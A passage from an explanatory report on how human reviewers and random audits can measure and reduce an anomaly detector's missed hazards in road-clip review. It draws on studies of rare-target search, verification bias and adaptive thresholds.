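The low-prevalence effect arises partly because people stop searching too soon. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Some misses may instead be slips in responding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing the "no target" button and answer before they have finished looking. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught such slips, so an undo button is a simple precaution for clip review.

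The effect of deadlines is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with short time limits and those without any, but the tasks with short limits may also have been simpler. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that the average time for two readings of an examination fell from 21 seconds to 13 with the detector. Readers may have become more efficient or less careful, and the cancers missing from the results suggest that less careful reading explains at least some of the drop.

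Fatigue is a separate problem, and none of these experiments varied the length of a shift. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers while reading 100 cases in about three hours than they did in normal work. People find it harder to stay attentive when the events they are watching for almost never happen, as the operator in Tempe did. A filter should help by making anomalies more frequent. At ten seconds a clip, a reviewer would see an anomaly about every 2 hours and 47 minutes in unfiltered recordings, and about every four minutes in the flagged queue.

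### Adding known hazards to the queue

If reviewers miss hazards because they rarely see any, a company could add some to the cases they review. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. In one version of the task, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after the student answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays in this version, with no rise in false alarms.

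In a later experiment, students searched for two targets, T and O, and 80% of the inserted displays contained the same target. Recall in the ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4% overall. It rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target inserted more often, while the gain for the other was too small to distinguish from chance. In another version, one target never appeared in the inserted displays, and students found it no more often than before. Eye tracking showed that students looked at about as many objects as before but looked first at those that resembled the target they had seen most, which may explain these results.

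This is a serious limit for road anomalies, which are varied by definition. Inserted clips of lost tyres might make reviewers better at finding tyres but not ladders. Becker and colleagues think that a varied set might teach people to search for a whole category, such as weapons, but they haven't tested this. Inserting one clip for every five real ones would also add about 4,200 clips to the flagged queue, or nearly 12 hours of work.

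Airports use threat image projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag and tells the screener at once if they spot it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. The US performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is there.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven experiments by Wolfe's group, in which only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and those bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. However, inserted cases also measure each reviewer's recall on the hazards they contain, which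 a company needs to know to set the limits for clearing, reviewing and acting.

### Other ways to help reviewers

Becker and colleagues also review a series of attempts to change the search itself, most of which failed.

| Change to the task | Effect on misses of rare targets |
|---|---|
| Showing people which parts of the image they haven't looked at | No improvement |
| Making them wait before they can answer | The low-prevalence effect remained |
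| Showing half the objects at a time | No reduction in the effect |
| Recording them on video | Better detection overall, but the same effect |
| Asking which object most resembles the target | The effect disappeared, but people had to pick something in every image |
| Asking that first, then whether it really is the target | The effect returned |

The last two rows suggest that people can often locate a rare target and then decide not to report it. Rewards may change that decision. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, although prevalence still had more influence.

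A second reader can catch some of what the first one missed, as in the million-clip example. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment in which adding a second reader also reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. Targets are equally rare for both readers, so both may raise their thresholds.

Hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has made a first judgment should reduce automation bias. It also leaves a record of every answer that the reviewer changes after seeing the score. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, from 2026, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before and after seeing the AI output. When they changed a category, they gave two reasons about equally often: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence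 changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Hiding the score is a sensible recommendation for now, but its benefit hasn't been measured. Every trainee in this experiment made a first rating without the AI, so the results can't show whether this order prevents more errors than showing the output from the start.

Showing reviewers the evidence for a flag isn't a sufficient safeguard. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists dropped 39 cancers even though they could see the detector's marks and their scores. Presentation also matters. *The message matters* reports that when cancers were rare, changing a detector's yes-or-no recommendation affected how many cancers people found. A designer would have to test each display with both wrong and right suggestions. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on breast imaging, labels several claims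 about AI and bias as theoretical because direct evidence from clinics is limited.

Rotating reviewers and giving them regular breaks are also reasonable precautions, but these experiments don't show how many misses they would prevent. Becker and colleagues suggest using inserted targets to tell when a reviewer's performance has dropped and they need a break. That would take many insertions, because a reviewer whose recall had fallen from 90% to 70% would still find five out of five inserted hazards about one time in six.

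## Checking the cases the detector passed over

Reviewers who receive only the flagged clips can identify every false alarm, but they can't find hazards in the clips the detector discarded. Those misses come to light only if someone happens to notice them. To learn how many hazards its detector misses, a company also has to check some of the discarded clips.

### Why reviewed cases flatter a detector

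In the million-clip example, the detector flagged 20,930 clips, 950 of which showed an anomaly. It discarded the other 979,070, which contained 50 more. If reviewers check only the flagged clips and label them all correctly, they find 950 anomalies. The detector flagged all of these, so its recall on the reviewed clips is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the detector had missed 5,000 anomalies instead of 50. The false-alarm rate is much easier to calculate because nearly all the discarded clips are harmless. Dividing the 19,980 false alarms by roughly a million gives about 2%, whatever the exact number of misses.

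Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to have the definitive test than people who test negative. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called "selective labels", as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains.

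*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans (50 × 100 / 75) and 50 with normal ones (5 × 400 / 40). The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%.

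This correction assumes that the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy were typical of all 400. If doctors chose them because they had symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them, and 57% is too low. The result also depends on very few cases. The corrected sensitivity would be 87% if one of the 40 had cancer instead of five, and 100% if none did. Cronin and Vickers found that in a simulated study of 5,000 people, with one in ten verified, the corrected ROC area was about as imprecise as an estimate from 100 fully verified people.

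### Auditing discarded clips at random

A company can avoid the first of these problems by choosing the discarded clips at random. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, describe this design for software that searches medical records. Reviewers check every flagged record and a random sample of the others, then calculate

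estimated recall = a / (a + c × N / m)

Here a is the number of real cases among the flagged records, c the number of misses in the sample, m the sample size and N the number of unflagged records. In simulations, this method gave much less biased estimates than treating the reviewed records as the full set.

If the company samples 10,000 of its 979,070 discarded clips, each missed anomaly in the sample represents about 98 among all the discarded clips. The sample would contain 0.5 missed anomalies on average, so it would most likely contain none.

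| Misses in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | Recall shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | At least 76% |
| 1 | 31% | 91% | At least 67% |
| 2 | 8% | 83% | At least 61% |

None of these results gives the true recall, which is 95%. If reviewers find no misses, then by the rule of three, up to 0.03% of the discarded clips, or 294, could still be misses. The company could then claim only that its recall is above 950 / (950 + 294), or about 76%. It shouldn't report 100% with no margin of error, although the usual variance formula gives a margin of zero when the sample contains no misses.

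A much larger sample would support a stronger claim. In a sample of 97,907 discarded clips, reviewers would find five misses on average, and finding exactly five would show that recall is at least about 90%. But watching that many clips would take 272 hours, nearly five times as long as reviewing all the flagged ones.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more in this audit because people tend to overlook rare targets, and only about one discarded clip in 20,000 contains an anomaly. If reviewers recognise only 70% of anomalies and find none in the sample, the detector could have missed up to 420 anomalies instead of 294, and the lower limit on recall falls from 76% to 69%.

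Their false alarms can distort the estimate even more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses a language model to label online content, calculates that when 0.1% of items are real violations, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest makes about half of the reported violations false. In the clip audit, the same error rate would produce twenty false "misses" for every real one, and the estimated recall would be about 48%. A second person should therefore check every supposed miss, which takes little time because there are so few.

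### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Misses are often more common just below the threshold than far below it, so a company can find more of them by sampling more heavily there. It then has to reweight the results. If it samples one clip in 10 from one group and one in 200 from another, each miss found in the first group counts as 10 and each miss found in the second counts as 200.

Suppose the 50,000 discarded clips with the highest scores contain 40 of the 50 misses, and the other 929,070 contain 10. The table compares three ways of choosing 10,000 clips. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses.

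| Clips near the threshold | Clips from the rest | Typical error | Misses possible in the rest if the sample has none there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 511 (simple random sample) | 9,489 | 70 | 294 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 47 | 557 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 70 | 1,394 |

Dividing the sample equally between clips near the threshold and all other clips reduces the typical error by a third compared with a simple random sample. Taking 80% from near the threshold removes that gain, because a single miss found among the other clips would then count as 465 misses. Both designs also provide less evidence about confident misses, such as a tyre that the network classifies as road with a probability of 0.97. An equal split is therefore useful for tracking monthly changes in recall, but a simple random sample is better for ruling out a large number of confident misses.

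In experiments, the benefit depended on how well the score predicted errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided cases into groups and sampled the cases most likely to be errors more heavily within each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave about the same precision as 900 chosen at random. On a small breast-cancer dataset, sampling by a poorly matched score without first grouping the cases was slightly worse than random sampling. They measured all classification errors together, so the gain for misses alone could be different. Tang and colleagues found that sampling by estimated risk helped when misses were concentrated in certain risk groups, but otherwise made little difference.

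### Evidence that doesn't depend on the detector's score

A second detector of a different kind can search the discarded clips for misses. It can also help estimate how many remain, using a method ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose the second detector finds 760 of the 950 anomalies that the first one flagged, or 80%. If it also finds 40 anomalies among the discarded clips, and its detection rate there is also 80%, then the first detector missed 50 in all and 10 remain to be found.

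This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. If both tend to miss small, dark objects, the second may find only 10 of the first detector's 50 misses. The company would then estimate 12 or 13 misses and recall of almost 99%. Using a different sensor or method, such as lidar geometry instead of a camera network, makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out.

Events after a clip can also reveal a miss, as interval cancers do in breast screening. Suppose the recordings come from cars with human drivers, who brake hard for 30 of the 50 missed anomalies and in 0.1% of the harmless discarded clips. Reviewers could check the 1,009 clips with hard braking in less than three hours and find 30 misses. If drivers braked hard for 60% of the flagged anomalies, the company could estimate the total number of misses as 30 / 0.6, or 50.

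That estimate is too low if drivers also react less often to the objects that the detector misses, perhaps because those objects are harder to see. Hard braking also can't reveal an object that a driver steered around gently or drove over without harm. Collisions are stronger evidence of a dangerous miss, but there may be too few of them to calculate a rate.

A company can also add clips of known anomalies to the recordings before they reach the detector. If it adds 1,000 and the detector flags 950, recall on the added clips is 95%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Nobody has to watch any discarded clips to calculate this. If the flagged clips then go to reviewers who don't know which are planted, the company can measure the recall of the whole process. But the result applies only to objects like those in the planted clips, and objects pasted into footage may be easier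 to detect than real ones. The planted clips must also not have been in the detector's training data, because it may have learned to recognise them.

### Using reviewers' answers to move the threshold

Reviewers' answers can also improve the detector, but answers about flagged cases can only correct false alarms. In the factory experiments by Abbas and colleagues, these corrections sometimes made the detector worse, mainly on products whose normal appearance it already represented well. Nearly all of this harm disappeared when the detector stored only features unlike those it already had. To learn when its threshold is too high, a detector also needs labels for some of the cases it accepts as familiar.

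Vishwakarma and colleagues designed a system that collects both kinds of label and adjusts the threshold after each case. Their "false positive" is a miss in the terms used here. The system works as follows:

1. At first, it sends every case to an expert.
2. Once it has a usable threshold, it sends every flagged case and a random 20% of accepted ones.
3. It uses the unfamiliar cases that the expert has identified to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold. A miss found among the accepted cases counts five times, because the expert sees only one accepted case in five.
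4. It adds a margin for chance, then chooses the threshold that flags the fewest cases while keeping the estimated miss rate plus the margin within 5%.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval would be too narrow here. The system checks its estimate after every case and compares many thresholds, so it would eventually accept an unsafe threshold that looked safe by chance. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that a wider margin holds, with a chosen probability, for all times and thresholds at once. Because this margin can be much wider than necessary, they use a smaller one in their experiments, with constants tuned in a simulation.

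In tests on small photographs, a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images missed far more than 5% of the unfamiliar ones. The adaptive system kept misses within 5%, but a version without the margin did not.

The system needs many unfamiliar cases before it can reduce the expert's work. In a simulation where 20% of cases were unfamiliar, it found its first usable threshold after an average of 1,770 cases. When 2.5% were unfamiliar, it needed 14,167 cases. Both figures correspond to about 354 unfamiliar cases. If only one clip in 1,000 shows an anomaly, as in the fleet example, reaching 354 would take about 354,000 clips and 983 hours of review. Checking 20% of the accepted clips after that would take another 544 hours per million clips. A company could check a smaller share, but each miss found would then count for more and the margin would widen.

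### When the unfamiliar cases change

The guarantee assumes that the unfamiliar cases keep coming from the same distribution. It still holds if they become more or less common, or if the familiar cases change. But if fallen branches replace lost tyres and the detector scores the branches as more familiar, the old threshold may miss too many of them.

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested a version that estimates the miss rate from only the most recent unfamiliar cases. It detects a change when this estimate exceeds 5% by more than the margin. Using fewer cases lets it react sooner but widens the margin, so it flags more familiar cases. After a change, it can also restart by sending every case to the expert again, but this brings back the initial workload.

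A fixed scoring function also limits how much a new threshold can help. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore uses the expert's answers to retrain that function as well. A small network learns to separate the unfamiliar images found so far from familiar training images, and the system then sets a new threshold for the network's scores. *ASAT* also calls a miss a "false positive".

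When the kinds of unfamiliar image stayed the same, both the older system and ASAT kept misses within 5%. ASAT eventually accepted more familiar images without review than the older system did, over 40% more in some tests. When the unfamiliar images became harder to distinguish from familiar ones, misses temporarily exceeded the limit. In one comparison, ASAT at first exceeded it by more than the older system did, because its scoring function had specialised in the earlier images, but it recovered quickly.

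The proof for ASAT covers a stricter version, which estimates misses only from cases collected after the latest retraining. The tested version reuses older cases and has a tuned margin, so its results support the method but don't confirm the guarantee. Yamada and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right. If the expert mistook unfamiliar cases for familiar ones, and the detector tended to accept those same cases, the estimated miss rate would be too low.

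A retrained detector can also miss cases that the earlier version caught. *STRAL* (2026) describes a screen for network-security alerts that learns from 2,000 labels. In one test, the updated version detected 3,000 attack events that the original had missed, but missed 2,328 that the original had detected. Overall recall rose, so anyone who looked only at that figure would not have seen these losses. A company should therefore retest an updated detector on the hazards that the old one found.

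### Choosing which accepted cases to check

CHILD, the medical system by Ye and colleagues, needs much less review, because physicians see at most 5% of cases. It estimates a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases from the scores seen so far, and sends physicians only cases that fall just on the familiar side. It then uses each answer to adjust the scores of similar later images, with larger adjustments when the resemblance is very close.

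The paper's "false positive" is also a miss. The average improvement in FPR95 hides large differences between the four datasets.

| Dataset | FPR95 without feedback | FPR95 with CHILD |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC-4 (skin) | 85.37% | 67.74% |
| Skin-40 (skin) | 75.72% | 73.73% |
| NCT-CRC (tissue) | 51.31% | 22.36% |
| BreakHis (tissue) | 78.13% | 77.24% |

ISIC-4 and NCT-CRC account for about 94% of the total improvement, and feedback hardly helped on the other two datasets. CHILD also doesn't guarantee a limit on the miss rate. It doesn't sample images that score well above the boundary, so if the detector scores a disease's images as clearly familiar, the physician may never see one.

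PairAudit, a network-security method by Tao and Jiang, searches for these confident errors outside the usual queue of least certain cases. In the four main tasks, it prioritized cases the detector had labeled harmless, so it was searching for missed attacks rather than false alarms.

The table shows the average number of errors corrected when reviewers could check 10% of cases. Trust Score is an older method that ranks cases by how well a prediction fits similar known examples.

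| Dataset and new attack type | Least certain cases first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON, XSS | 383 | 463 | 550 |

Trust Score did better than PairAudit in two of the four tasks. In the X-IIoTID task, PairAudit corrected 461 more errors on the new attack type and 121 fewer on familiar cases. This trade-off is worthwhile unless an error on a familiar case does about four times as much harm as one on the new attack type. Tao and Jiang selected the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers made no mistakes.

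By trying a few new cases first, PairAudit can prevent a bad change to the queue. On a control dataset of physicists and their co-authors, it rejected the proposed cases after 66 labels. Reviewers then corrected 1,097 errors, compared with 1,120 under uncertainty ranking and 863 if they had adopted the new cases without a trial.

PairAudit and CHILD both select cases for review based on their scores or predictions, so the error rate among those cases can't be used to estimate the error rate among the rest. To estimate that rate, a company using either method would need to reserve some of its reviews for a random sample of the cases left out.
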